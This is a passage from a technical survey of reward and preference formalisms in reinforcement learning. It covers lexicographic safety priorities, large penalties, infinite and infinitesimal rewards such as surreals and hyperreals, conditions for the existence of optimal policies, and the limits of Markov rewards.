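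The theorem assumes that every diagonal entry of $\Gamma$ is below 1, so it does not cover the safety model, whose top-left entry is exactly 1. The preprint contains both results but does not reconcile them.

The assumption does matter in general. Suppose an agent's first priority is to reach an exit eventually, without discounting, and its second is to collect a point for every step it waits by the exit, with a discount factor of 0.9. Waiting one more step before leaving is always better, but an agent that waits forever never reaches the exit, so no policy is best.

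This problem does not arise when the goal is to avoid disaster, because an agent that waits forever in a safe place has succeeded. Let $m(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of ever meeting disaster from state $s$, and allow only actions that keep the expected value of $m$ the same from one step to the next. Since $m$ equals 1 once a disaster has happened and is never negative, the probability of disaster within any number of steps cannot exceed $m(s)$. Every policy that uses only these actions thus achieves the minimum risk. Finding the one with the highest return is an ordinary discounted problem, provided that $\gamma(e)$ is always below 1. Finite safety models therefore have a stationary best policy.

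### Priority or a large penalty

An engineer might try to get the same behaviour from a single number by subtracting a large penalty for disaster. Suppose one action has a 0.100 probability of disaster and an expected return of 10, while a bolder action has a 0.101 probability and an expected return of 1,000. The lexicographic agent takes the cautious action. With a penalty of $\lambda$, an ordinary agent agrees only if

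$$10 - 0.100\lambda > 1000 - 0.101\lambda,$$

which means that $\lambda$ must exceed 990,000. If the bolder action's probability of disaster were 0.1001 instead, the penalty would have to exceed 9.9 million.

Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic stationary policies. Let $G$ be the largest difference in return between any two of them, and $\delta$ the smallest nonzero difference in risk. Any penalty above $G/\delta$ gives the same optimal policy as strict priority. However, $\delta$ can be tiny, since even twenty states with two actions each give about a million policies. No single penalty works in every environment, because for any penalty one can construct two actions whose risks differ too little for that penalty to match strict priority.

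A penalty that makes the right plan score highest may still rank the others wrongly. Suppose plans X, Y and Z have risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and returns of 10, 10 and 1,000. A penalty above 9,900 makes X the best. Now suppose a random device picks X with probability 0.5005 and Y otherwise. This mixture has a risk of 0.1999 and a return of 10, so a lexicographic agent prefers it to Z. The penalty would have to exceed 9.9 million to rank the mixture above Z, and the required penalty grows without limit as the odds get closer to even. The ranking of the other plans matters if the best one becomes unavailable.

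A limit on risk behaves differently again. Shakerinava and colleagues describe an agent that has to reach a target on the far side of a dangerous area. Under strict priority or a risk limit of zero, it goes all the way round, while a moderate penalty or a small risk allowance can lead it to cut through. But if every action carries some risk, as in the example above, no plan meets a limit of zero, whereas strict priority still selects the least dangerous plan.

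None of this shows that a designer should want strict priority. Giving up 990 points to reduce the risk of a disaster by one in a thousand may be sensible if the disaster is a death and the points are parcels, but less so if it is a broken window. Shakerinava and colleagues say that ranked lists are appropriate only when the objectives cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

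### Learning with priorities

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári brought lexicographic objectives into reinforcement learning in 1998. In 2015 Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib published a planning method that calculates the values of states for each priority in turn. They proved that it converges if each objective may fall short of its best value by some amount, called slack. In 2022 Skalse and colleagues published a family of learning algorithms with proofs of convergence. Some of these methods estimate how good each action is for every objective, keep the actions that do best on the first, and then choose among those by the second. These methods have to list every action, so they don't suit a robot arm that can move by any amount in any direction.

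In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) describe the few earlier methods for ranked objectives as heuristics without theoretical guarantees, because the Bellman recursion does not apply to them. They also note that some of these methods fail even to reach the goal. Their alternative adjusts the policy directly by following gradients, the directions in which a small change to the policy's parameters improves an objective fastest.

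*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea further. Its method finds the direction $d$ closest to the gradient of the lowest-priority objective, subject to $g_i \cdot d \ge 0$ for every higher-priority objective $i$, where $g_i$ is that objective's gradient. Suppose the safety gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the speed gradient is $(-1, 1)$. Following the speed gradient would reduce safety, so the method removes the harmful part and moves in the direction $(0, 1)$. This protects safety only approximately, because a gradient describes only very small changes. Under the convergence theorem, the method may also settle on a policy that is better only than nearby policies.

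For each update, the method picks a random number $N$ and considers only the top $N$ objectives, to prevent the lower priorities from dominating early training. Qiu and colleagues tested it in a simulated square area with an obstacle between the start and the goal. The agent's priorities, in order, were to stay inside the boundary, avoid the obstacle and reach the goal. They trained each method for a million steps with each of ten random seeds. Their method completed all three tasks. Skalse and colleagues' policy-gradient method and Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm both scored higher on reaching the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle. In versions with two goals, the new method without its random choice of $N$ ended up scoring higher on the less important goal.

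The projection step was also faster, at least for short lists of priorities. With one goal it took 0.93 milliseconds, compared with 18 to 27 for three general-purpose solvers. With 50 goals it took 686 milliseconds, compared with 702 for the fastest solver, and with 100 goals it was slightly slower. These results are encouraging, but they come from one simple simulated world. The score for staying inside the boundary averaged 98, slightly short of perfect, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to random exploration that remained at the end of training.

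*LexiSafe* (2026) trains an agent on previously recorded data, in several phases, with safety ranked above performance. *EvoIdeator* (2026) uses what it calls a lexicographic reward to train a system that proposes scientific ideas. The reward is based on a checklist of five primary items, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. If an idea passes at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it passes. Otherwise, its reward is the number of items it passes on the whole list. This reward is a single number with a threshold, and it does not respect the stated priorities. An idea that passes all five primary items gets 5, while one that passes only three primary items but all four secondary ones gets 7.

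### When exact ties are rare

If the risks of two plans could be any numbers, they would almost never be exactly equal. A robot with a strict priority on safety would then almost never take parcels, the second entry of its list, into account.

Ties do occur when a model has enough structure. For example, several routes may have no risk, or they may all cross the same dangerous bridge. Researchers who want the lower priorities to matter can also build ties in. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025), a study of repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs, did so in experiments with ten options and three objectives. Three options tied for best on the first objective, two of those also tied on the second, and the third objective decided between them.

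Real agents have to estimate risks, and estimates rarely tie even when the true values do. An agent would need about 720,000 trials of each action before the difference between a risk of 0.100 and a risk of 0.101 reached two standard errors. With fewer trials, one action may look safer only by chance. The lexicographic agent will then ignore a return of 1,000 because of a difference in risk that may not exist.

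Slack seems to solve this problem. The designer could tell the robot to treat two plans as equally safe if their risks are within one percentage point, and then compare their returns. Consider three plans:

| Plan | Risk of disaster | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0% | 10 |
| B | 10.8% | 20 |
| C | 11.6% | 30 |

B beats A because their risks are close enough and B has the higher return. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because their risks differ by 1.6 points. Allowing slack in pairwise comparisons therefore breaks transitivity and exposes the robot to a money pump.

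Qiu and colleagues' general definition instead measures slack from the best available plan. When all three plans are available, A is the safest, C is too far behind it, and the robot picks B. If A becomes unavailable, B is the safest, C is within one point of it, and the robot switches to C. Removing a plan the robot wasn't going to choose changes its choice, so no complete and transitive ranking of the plans can explain what it does.

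A fixed cut-off avoids both problems. Suppose any risk up to 11% counts as acceptable, and the robot compares acceptable plans by return and the others by risk. This ranks B first, A second and C third, whatever other plans are available. But it breaks independence, just as the energy budget did. Mixing each of B and C evenly with a plan that has no risk and no return brings both mixtures under the cut-off, and the one containing C then wins on return. The other two kinds of slack also break independence, because mixing each of A and C with the same safe plan brings their risks within one point of each other and reverses the choice between them.

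Slack also fails to restore continuity, because leaving the permitted range still outweighs any return. Within that range, slack reverses the designer's priorities. The robot will accept an extra 0.9 points of risk to deliver one more parcel, which an agent with a penalty of 990,000 would never do.

Small allowances can also add up. If a robot makes 100 decisions in a row and each adds a 0.1% chance of disaster, the total risk is about 9.5%. The designer could set one allowance for the whole plan, but the robot would then have to remember how much it had already used. Its preferences would no longer be memoryless, and it could no longer plan from the current state alone. A designer willing to use slack has already accepted some trade-off between risk and return. A penalty makes that trade-off explicit and satisfies all four original axioms.

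## Rewards with infinite and infinitesimal values

A designer who wants strict priority could also keep a single reward and make the penalty for disaster infinite. For example, a robot surgeon should, above all else, avoid killing a patient. But standard learning algorithms fail if a reward is minus infinity, so engineers choose an arbitrary large penalty instead. In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) argues that such substitutes can mislead an agent, and that some tasks need rewards from a richer number system.

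### A gap of fixed size

The real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that adding any positive number to itself enough times gives a total larger than any given number. Songs can't be added together, so Alexander restates the property using a relation $x \ll y$, meaning "$x$ is significantly less than $y$". A collection is Archimedean if, for every infinite sequence $x_0 \ll x_1 \ll x_2 \ll \cdots$ of its members and every $y$ in the collection, there is some $x_i$ with $y \ll x_i$.

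Suppose a composing robot could write an endless series of songs, each significantly more beautiful than the last, and also a masterpiece $y$ that is significantly more beautiful than all of them. This collection is not Archimedean. A scoring function $f$ measures it accurately, in Alexander's sense, if there is a fixed gap $r > 0$ such that

$$x \ll z \iff f(x) \le f(z) - r.$$

No real-valued function $f$ can give each song in the series a score at least $r > 0$ higher than the one before and still keep every song's score below that of the masterpiece $y$. Song $x_n$ would score at least $f(x_0) + nr$, which is more than $f(y)$ for large enough $n$.

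Beauty may not have this structure, so Alexander also gives a mathematical example. The first theory is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and each later theory adds to the previous one the claim that the previous one is consistent. Each theory is significantly stronger than the last. Peano arithmetic plus the claim that all these theories are consistent together is significantly stronger than every one of them. A system rewarded for the strength of the theories it writes would therefore need reward values beyond the real numbers.

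Alexander concludes that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence, because a generally intelligent system should be able to attempt such tasks. This conclusion is too strong, because the proof applies only to what real-valued rewards can express, not to what a system trained on them can understand. For example, a student can learn to compare infinite sets from a teacher who only marks answers right or wrong.

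### The two buttons

Alexander uses an example with two buttons to argue that a large finite reward can't stand in for an infinite one. The red button always gives 1 point. The blue button gives an infinite reward, $\omega$, on presses whose number is a power of 2 (1, 2, 4, 8, ...), and nothing on other presses.

Suppose the designer replaces $\omega$ with 1,000,000. After press $2^{19}$, or 524,288, the next blue reward is another 524,288 presses away, so pressing blue until then earns an average of almost 2 points per press. After press $2^{20}$, the next reward is 1,048,576 presses away. Pressing red that many times earns 1,048,576 points, so the agent now does better by switching to red, whereas with an infinite reward it should stay with blue.

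This calculation ignores discounting, and discounting makes the agent switch much earlier. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing red forever is worth 10 points. After blue press 128, the next blue reward of a million points is 128 presses away, so it is worth only about 1.5 points.

The designer could make the stand-in grow, so that press $2^j$ gives $1{,}000{,}000 \times 2^j$ points. Without discounting, this keeps the agent pressing the blue button. Alexander objects that the designer has built the right answer into the reward, which is possible only because the example is so simple. With a discount factor of 0.9, this fix eventually fails, because discounting over the lengthening waits shrinks the rewards faster than doubling increases them.

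In a finite environment, a large enough finite penalty can match strict priority. It can't in this example, because the waits grow without limit and the environment needs infinitely many states to keep count. However, the example has only two levels of value, and a ranked list can represent them with two entries, the number of infinite rewards and the number of points.

### When the size of a gap matters

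Real numbers can still put the songs in the right order. The designer could score the series 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and give the masterpiece 1. Fractions can represent any complete order on a countable collection, meaning one whose members can be listed one after another. She goes through the list and gives each item a fraction in the right place among those already scored, with tied items sharing a fraction. There is always room because there is another fraction between any two. Alexander recognises this, but points out that the differences between the scores of successive songs must then shrink towards zero.

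Whether this is a problem depends on what "significantly" means. Someone could find each song clearly better than the last without thinking that every improvement is at least some fixed size. A fixed gap is more natural when it stands for the smallest difference a person can notice. A coffee drinker might be unable to taste one extra grain of sugar, but easily taste a thousand. She is then indifferent between each cup and the next, but not between the first and the last, so her indifference is not transitive. Mathematicians call such a relation a semiorder, and represent it by a function $u$ such that $y$ is noticeably better than $x$ exactly when $u(x) + 1 < u(y)$. No such function exists if an endless sequence of noticeable improvements has something above it, or an endless sequence of noticeable declines has something below it, a fact that Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024) describe as well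 known in *Partial representations of orderings*. Alexander's theorem uses essentially the same obstacle. Ruling out this obstacle is not always enough, because the full characterisation that Estevan (2020) gives for a broad class of semiorders, in *A Debreu's Open Gap Lemma for semiorders*, also requires a condition called s-separability.

If the robot only has to choose one song, the order is enough. The sizes of the gaps between scores matter when it faces lotteries or adds up rewards over time. Suppose the first three songs score 0, 1/2 and 3/4, and the masterpiece scores 1. The robot will then value the second song the same as a coin flip between the first song and the masterpiece, and two performances of the second song the same as one of the masterpiece. With any positive real scores, enough performances of the second song will outweigh the masterpiece. If the designer thinks they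 never should, she needs an infinite reward or a ranked list. If her preferences satisfy the four original axioms, she can already get suitable real numbers from break-even questions.

### Choosing a number system

Alexander proposes two repairs. One is to stop using numerical rewards and instead tell the agent which actions, or sequences of actions, are better than others. This avoids the problem only if the learning method doesn't convert the comparisons back into real-valued scores. The other is to take rewards from one of several number systems that contain infinite values.

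Simply adding the symbol $\infty$ to the real numbers does not work. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) compare two coin flips. Both pay $\infty$ on heads, but on tails the first pays 10,000 and the second costs 10,000. The first is clearly better, yet both have an expected value of $\infty$. A gamble that could produce either $\infty$ or $-\infty$ would have no expected value.

The ordinals extend the counting numbers beyond all finite numbers to $\omega$, $\omega + 1$ and so on. The order of addition matters. Adding one person to the front of an endless queue leaves the same arrangement, so $1 + \omega = \omega$, but adding someone behind everyone else makes a longer one, so $\omega + 1$ is larger than $\omega$. A robot would therefore get no credit for delivering a parcel before earning $\omega$, but would get credit for delivering it afterward. The robot also could not calculate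 the value of a coin flip for $\omega$, because no ordinal equals half of $\omega$.

Three other systems avoid these problems. The most concrete uses formal Laurent series, such as $3\varepsilon^{-1} + 5 - 2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is infinitesimal (positive but smaller than every positive real number) and $\varepsilon^{-1}$ is infinite. The larger of two series is the one with the larger coefficient at the lowest power of $\varepsilon$ where they differ. Alexander considers these series practical for simple tasks but still too limited in general, because the sequence $\varepsilon^{-1}, \varepsilon^{-2}, \varepsilon^{-3}, \dots$ eventually exceeds any given series, so no reward can be greater than all of its terms.

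*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) explains hyperreal numbers as sequences of real numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number, and 1, 1/2, 1/3, … represents an infinitesimal. Addition works term by term. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions, and a free ultrafilter determines which sets are large. Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that nobody can write one down explicitly, so Alexander expects hyperreals to be more useful for proving theorems than for running agents.

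John Conway discovered the surreal numbers while studying games such as Go. Each surreal number is the simplest one that lies above one set of existing numbers and below another. For example, $\omega$ is the simplest number above 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and $1/\omega$ is the simplest above 0 and below 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The surreal numbers also include $\omega - 1$ and $\omega/2$. Alexander considers them the most promising candidate because they need no ultrafilter and contain all the well-known alternatives, but he hesitates to call them practical.

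All three systems are ordered fields, which means that the four arithmetic operations follow the usual rules and that multiplying by a positive number preserves order. Every lottery with finitely many outcomes therefore has an expected value, and ranking these lotteries by expected value satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. In the earlier example, the two coin flips are now worth $0.5\omega + 5{,}000$ and $0.5\omega - 5{,}000$, so the better one ranks higher.

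Continuity still fails for ordinary probabilities, because any positive real chance of gaining $\omega$ is worth more than a certain gain of 1. Chen and Rubio restore it by allowing surreal probabilities, so that a $1/\omega$ chance of gaining $\omega$ is worth exactly 1. They use these probabilities to prove a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. In *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility*, Molnar (2017) obtains a related result for hyperreals by weakening one of the axioms that Leonard Savage used to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences.

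Surreal probabilities also limit which preferences the theory can describe. Chen and Rubio imagine Theresa, who values salvation at $\omega$ and thinks that one religion has a 0.6 chance of providing it and another a 0.4 chance. The first religion's expected value is higher by $0.2\omega$, so no amount of money will persuade her to choose the second. But if the probabilities differed by only $1/\omega$, the expected values would differ by 1, and a modest bribe would persuade her. Chen and Rubio acknowledge that their theory cannot represent someone who would refuse every bribe even then.

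### Infinite values as lists

Suppose the delivery robot receives $-\omega$ for an injury and 1 for each parcel. The earlier plans with lists (−0.02, 30) and (−0.01, 3) are then worth $-0.02\omega + 30$ and $-0.01\omega + 3$, and the second is still better.

Hans Hahn's embedding theorem of 1907 shows that this correspondence is general. Two nonzero values are on the same level if, ignoring signs, some finite multiple of each exceeds the other. The numbers 5 and 1,000 are on the same level, but 5 and $\omega$ are not. Each value corresponds to a list with one real number for each level, and these lists are added entry by entry and compared lexicographically. Even if there are infinitely many levels, any two different lists have a first difference, because among any levels at which a list has nonzero entries, there is a highest one. If there is only one level, the values behave like ordinary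 real numbers, a result Otto Hölder published in 1901.

Melvin Hausner and James Wendel proved a version for vector spaces in 1952, and Hausner used it in his work on lexicographic utility two years later. Conway showed that each surreal number is a sum of real multiples of powers of $\omega$, and *Integration on the Surreals* (2022) notes that these sums are also ordered lexicographically.

Suitable lists can therefore express every ranking that infinite rewards can, but infinite rewards can also be multiplied together. In *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, Pedersen and Alexander (2025) strengthen Hahn's theorem by placing the lists inside an ordered field. They also show that complete preferences over gambles have an expected utility in such a field if they meet a coherence condition, which roughly requires that no finite combination of trades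 the agent accepts adds up to a loss.

No finite list can represent the preferences of the agent that values each extra day of operation infinitely more than the one before. With multiplication, a single number can represent them if $n$ days are worth $\omega^n$, and adding a day at the start multiplies the value by $\omega$. But the safety model for ranked lists needs a matrix because it discounts parcels and leaves disasters undiscounted. No single discount factor can replace that matrix, since multiplying by one number affects every level in the same way.

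### Sums that never settle

Suppose the robot earns 1 point per step with a discount factor of 0.9. After $t$ steps, its total is $10(1 - 0.9^t)$, which falls short of 10 by $10 \times 0.9^t$. In the real numbers, the sum converges to 10 because the shortfall eventually drops below any positive number. This fails once infinitesimals are included, because $0.9^t$ is a positive real number at every finite $t$ and so never falls below the infinitesimal $1/\omega$. The sum has no other natural limit either, since $10 - 1/\omega$ and $10 - 2/\omega$ are also above every running total.

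For hyperreals, the problem affects every sequence that keeps changing. *Ordered Fields, the Purge of Infinitesimals from Mathematics* (2015) notes that the intervals in any nested sequence of open intervals share a point. If the intervals run from 0 to ever smaller shortfalls, that point is positive and below every shortfall, so the shortfalls do not converge to zero. Rubinstein-Salzedo and Swaminathan (2013), in *Analysis on Surreal Numbers*, prove that ordinary sequences of surreals also converge only if they eventually stop changing. They show that sequences as long as the entire collection of ordinals can converge without doing so, but a robot that acts once a second will never complete such a sequence.

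*Naïve Infinitesimal Analysis* (2020) describes a system in which the powers of an infinitesimal converge to zero. A designer could use that infinitesimal as the discount factor, but each step would then matter infinitely more than everything after it.

She could also add up each level separately, so that the discounted injuries and the discounted parcels each have an ordinary real total. However, limits taken level by level do not always preserve the order. A reward of $\omega$ that arrives after $t$ steps is worth $0.9^t\omega$, which is infinite, and so greater than 1, for every $t$. Yet the coefficient $0.9^t$ shrinks to zero, so the limit is 0. A planner with ordinary bounded rewards can ignore everything beyond some distant date because the remainder is tiny, but with infinite rewards the remainder may be infinite at every date. The planner has to deal with the highest level first,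 as planners for ranked lists do.

Hyperreals can also define endless sums, by treating the sequence of running totals as a number. A robot that earns 1 point per step has running totals 1, 2, 3, …, which represent an infinite number. If it starts one step late, its totals are 0, 1, 2, …, which represent exactly one less. Every stream of rewards has a total, even without discounting, so any two streams are comparable. But some comparisons are arbitrary. Suppose the rewards in stream A are 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, … and those in stream B are 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. A is ahead by 1 after every odd step, and B is ahead by 1 after every even step. Which stream has the higher total depends on whether the ultrafilter used to construct the hyperreals counts the odd or the even positions as large, and nobody can write that ultrafilter down.

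Such questions have no more natural answer in the surreals. *Convergence on surreals* (2012) points out that the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, … seems like it should tend to $\omega$, but $\omega - 1$, $\omega/2$ and $\sqrt{\omega}$ are smaller than $\omega$ and also exceed every term. Chen and Rubio restrict their theory to finitely many states and leave infinite sums for later work.

### Computing with infinite numbers

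Some engineers already calculate with infinite numbers, using a simplified system called Alpha Theory. It adds an infinite number $\alpha$ that obeys the usual algebra, for example $\alpha(\alpha + 2) = \alpha^2 + 2\alpha$. *A Non-Archimedean Interior Point Method for Solving Lexicographic Multi-Objective Quadratic Programming Problems* (2021) uses these numbers to solve lexicographic optimisation problems, in which the objectives are ranked. *Informed deep hierarchical classification* (2024) uses the theory in machine learning, to sort items into nested categories. The 2024 paper notes that a computer can store such numbers in a finite binary form, and cites a theorem that turns any lexicographic optimisation problem into one with a single objective containing infinite or infinitesimal values.

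Neither method trains an agent to collect rewards over an endless future, so the problem of infinite sums doesn't arise. Alexander doesn't propose a learning algorithm for infinite rewards either. For a robot with only two priorities, storing $-0.02\alpha + 30$ differs little in practice from storing the list (−0.02, 30), because both contain the same two real numbers.

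## Objectives that no reward function can express

Ranked lists and infinite rewards still give each outcome a value and average the values. A designer could instead state the goal directly as a ranking of lotteries over histories, without assigning values. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, ask what conditions such a ranking must meet for an agent to have a best way of acting. Developers already train language models and robots on people's comparisons between outputs, and the theory behind these methods assumes the comparisons come from a hidden reward. Colaço Carr and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic and hard to check.

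The Direct Preference Process is a model with finitely many observations and actions and a fixed number of steps. The agent's next observation can depend on the entire history so far. For a chatbot, the observations are the user's messages and the actions are its replies. The model replaces the reward with a preference relation on lotteries over complete histories.

By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a reward function can express these preferences exactly when they satisfy the four original axioms. Because the reward can already depend on the whole history, adding memory doesn't help if the preferences break an axiom, although it does help with some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

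### A plan that stays best

Colaço Carr and colleagues call a policy optimal if, after every history that could arise, it does at least as well from there as any other policy. A complete preorder does not guarantee that such a policy exists.

In their counterexample, a robot has two turns. On each turn it rings a bell or stays silent, and then a light shows red or green with equal probability. More ringing is better if a lottery makes it certain that the robot began with silence and then saw green, and less ringing is better under any other lottery. This ranking is complete and transitive because it comes from a numerical score, which is the expected number of rings in the first case and minus that number in the second.

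At the start, no policy can make green certain, so the best plan is never to ring. If the robot stays silent and the light turns green, green is now certain and ringing is better. No policy is best both at the start and after the light turns green, so no policy is optimal.

Nobody would want this ranking, but the robot with the energy limit had the same problem when it abandoned its plan after a coin toss. In both cases, mixing reverses a preference. Here, "silence, green, ring" ranks above "silence, green, silence", but when each is mixed evenly with "silence, red, silence", the lottery that never rings ranks higher.

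Colaço Carr and colleagues rule out such reversals with a condition called consistency. For every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$A \succsim B \;\Rightarrow\; pA + (1-p)C \;\succsim\; pB + (1-p)C.$$

Full independence also requires the converse, so strict preferences stay strict. Under consistency alone, mixing can turn a strict preference into a tie but can't reverse it. Ties remain ties, since a tie is a preference in both directions and consistency preserves both.

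Their main theorem is that every complete, consistent preorder has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. The proof works backwards from the last turn, where there are finitely many actions and a complete order, so one action is best. One turn earlier, the agent's prospects are a mixture of what could follow each observation. Consistency means that replacing each continuation with the best one never makes the mixture worse. The agent can therefore fix its later choices and look for the best action now.

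This gives a version of the Bellman recursion without numbers. Let $D^\pi(h)$ be the lottery over complete histories that results from following policy $\pi$ after history $h$, and let $D^\pi(h \cdot a)$ be the lottery that results from taking action $a$ first. A policy is optimal if, after every history that could arise,

$$D^\pi(h) \succsim D^\pi(h \cdot a) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

When a reward expresses the preferences, this condition becomes the usual Bellman recursion. So planning backwards needs neither continuity nor full independence. The theorem covers strict priorities, for example, which satisfy full independence but not continuity.

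### A forbidden event

Colaço Carr and colleagues also give a ranking that fails full independence. The designer names a forbidden event, and a lottery with no chance of that event is worth its expected utility. A lottery with a probability $q > 0$ of the event is worth $\beta e^q$, where $\beta$ is a number below every utility. The published formula needs a negative $\beta$, because with a positive one, a higher probability of the event would give the lottery a higher value.

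Let $\beta = -1$, and consider two safe outcomes worth 1 and 2, so the second is better. Mixing either one evenly with the forbidden event gives a lottery worth $-e^{0.5}$, about −1.65, so the two mixtures tie. Full independence therefore fails, but consistency holds, because a lottery with more risk still has more risk after mixing.

Continuity fails as well. A mixture of the forbidden event and the outcome worth 2 is worth less than −1 if the forbidden event has any chance of occurring, and 2 if it has none, so no mixture is worth exactly 1. No reward function expresses this ranking, but an optimal policy always exists.

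The designer may not like that policy. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a bridge with a 1% risk of the forbidden event. Its prospects are worth $-e^{0.01}$ whether it keeps its parcels or first throws them in the river, so both actions are optimal. The Safety First axiom for ranked lists also puts every risky lottery below every safe one, but it keeps full independence. Under that axiom, the robot would keep its parcels because the risks are equal. Consistency guarantees that a best policy exists, but a designer who cares about anything besides the risk still has reason to want full independence.

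### Agents with limited memory

The backward calculation treats every history separately. With two actions and two possible observations, there are more than $10^{18}$ histories of thirty steps, so a real agent has to act on a summary of the history, such as the last few messages in a conversation. Colaço Carr and colleagues call this summary a feature. They prove that an agent which sees only features can be optimal if and only if, whenever several possible histories of the same length share a feature, some action is best after every one of them.

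The robot that should play music in exactly one of two rooms fails this test if it visits the kitchen, then the study, and remembers only which room it is in. The right action in the study depends on what it did in the kitchen, so no policy available to it is optimal. Yet a robot that always plays in the kitchen and never in the study does the job perfectly. It fails the test only because it would also stay silent in the study after a silent visit to the kitchen, which its policy rules out. This definition of optimality is therefore stricter than many designers need, although the strictness matters if the robot sometimes departs from its policy.

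Colaço Carr and colleagues also give two conditions that are easier to check and together are sufficient. First, the designer's ranking must depend only on how often the agent takes each action with each feature, perhaps giving some steps more weight than others, and the ranking of these frequencies must be complete and consistent. Second, the current feature and action must determine the probabilities of the next observation, and the feature, action and observation together must determine the next feature. They acknowledge that the second condition is strong. A chatbot that sees only the last five messages fails it whenever the user's next message depends on something said before those five.

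If the ranking of frequencies also satisfies full independence and continuity, a reward function on feature-action pairs can express it. This is an ordinary Markov reward defined on features instead of states.

### Balance, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study three kinds of task that designers commonly want. They use Markov rewards with a fixed discount factor and require the reward to rank all policies correctly. They argue that identifying the best policy would not be enough, because training rarely finds it and the reward then has to guide the search among worse policies.

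Skalse and Abate prove that, for tasks with several objectives, a single Markov reward can express the ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Their theorem resembles one the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. He showed that if a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi's theorem covers finitely many outcomes and all lotteries over them. Skalse and Abate needed a new proof because there can be infinitely many histories, and policies produce only some of the possible lotteries over them.

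The theorem rules out strict priorities and limits on one objective, except in trivial cases. It also rules out ranking policies by their lowest expected total on any objective, which a designer might do to keep several objectives in balance. Suppose a fair coin toss gives a robot either an option that scores (0, 10) on two objectives or a choice between options that score (10, 0) and (4, 4). Before the toss, the plan to choose (10, 0) has expected totals of (5, 5), so its minimum is 5, while the plan to choose (4, 4) has expected totals of (2, 7), so its minimum is 2. The robot therefore plans to choose (10, 0). If the toss leads to the choice, however, (4, 4) has the higher minimum, so the robot drops its plan and this ranking fails consistency too.

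The earlier rule, which scores each complete history by its lower total and then averages the scores, avoids this problem. A coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) scores 0 instead of 5, and the robot sticks to its plan, though it has to remember its totals so far.

Attitudes to risk also depend on running totals. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. A designer could produce this preference by maximising the expected square root of the total. But under this objective, an agent that already has 100 points should take the gamble, because the expected square root of its total would be 10.27, compared with 10.25 for the certain gain. The right action therefore depends on past rewards, which a Markov reward ignores.

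Their theorem covers every such transformation. If two Markov rewards with the same discount factor, of at least 0.5, rank all conceivable histories alike, their totals differ only in zero and unit. Skalse and Abate leave open whether the limit must be 0.5, but some limit is necessary. For example, with a discount factor of 0.1, suppose one reward assigns 0, 0.5 and 1 to three possible steps, and another assigns them 0, 0.6 and 1. Under both, the first step at which two histories differ decides which is better, because the rewards for that step differ by at least 0.4 and all later steps together can offset at most about 0.11 of that difference. The two rewards therefore rank all histories alike, yet their totals differ by more than a change of zero and unit.

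The fixed discount factor matters as well. Suppose the designer adds up rewards without discounting and measures a finite history's utility as $u = 1 - e^{-kG}$, where $G$ is the total and $k$ is a positive number. This is a standard way to model aversion to risk. If a step $t$ earns $r$ and a history $h$ follows, then

$$u(t \cdot h) = (1 - e^{-kr}) + e^{-kr}\,u(h).$$

This is a Markov reward of $1 - e^{-kr}$ with a step-dependent discount of $e^{-kr}$, which Bowling and colleagues allow. With $k = 0.1$, two steps with a reward of 5 each give $0.393 + 0.607 \times 0.393 = 0.632$, which equals $1 - e^{-1}$.

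The remaining tasks, which Skalse and Abate call modal, concern what an agent *could* do. An example is telling a robot "you should always be able to return to the start". The robot must keep a way back open, even if it never uses it. An ordinary reward can express this for any one building, because the designer can list the rooms with no way back and penalise entering them, but the list would be wrong in another building. Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible.

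These preferences need not break any axiom. But the designer has to know the environment in advance, and reinforcement learning is supposed to work without that knowledge. Modal instructions may also be safer when a simulation is imperfect. A robot that learns to avoid places from which it could quickly reach danger has some margin for error if the real danger is closer than the simulated one.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

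*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares these alternatives systematically. A formalism here is a way of writing down objectives, and each objective ranks the policies in an environment. The policies are stationary, meaning that they depend only on the current state. If $\mathrm{Ord}_X(E)$ is the set of policy rankings that formalism $X$ can produce in environment $E$, then $X$ is at least as expressive as $Y$ when

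$$\mathrm{Ord}_Y(E) \subseteq \mathrm{Ord}_X(E) \quad \text{for every environment } E.$$

The paper settles this question for all 289 ordered pairs of 17 formalisms and presents the answers in a Hasse diagram. A chain of one or more arrows leads from each formalism to those it can replace. If no chain leads from X to Y, Y can produce some ranking that X can't. The table below gives the same information, with equally expressive formalisms in the same row.

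| Formalism | What determines the ranking | What else it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted total | – |
| Limit-average reward | Long-run average reward per step | – |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a logical statement about the history is true | – |
| Reward machine | Discounted total, under reward rules that change as the history unfolds | Markov reward |
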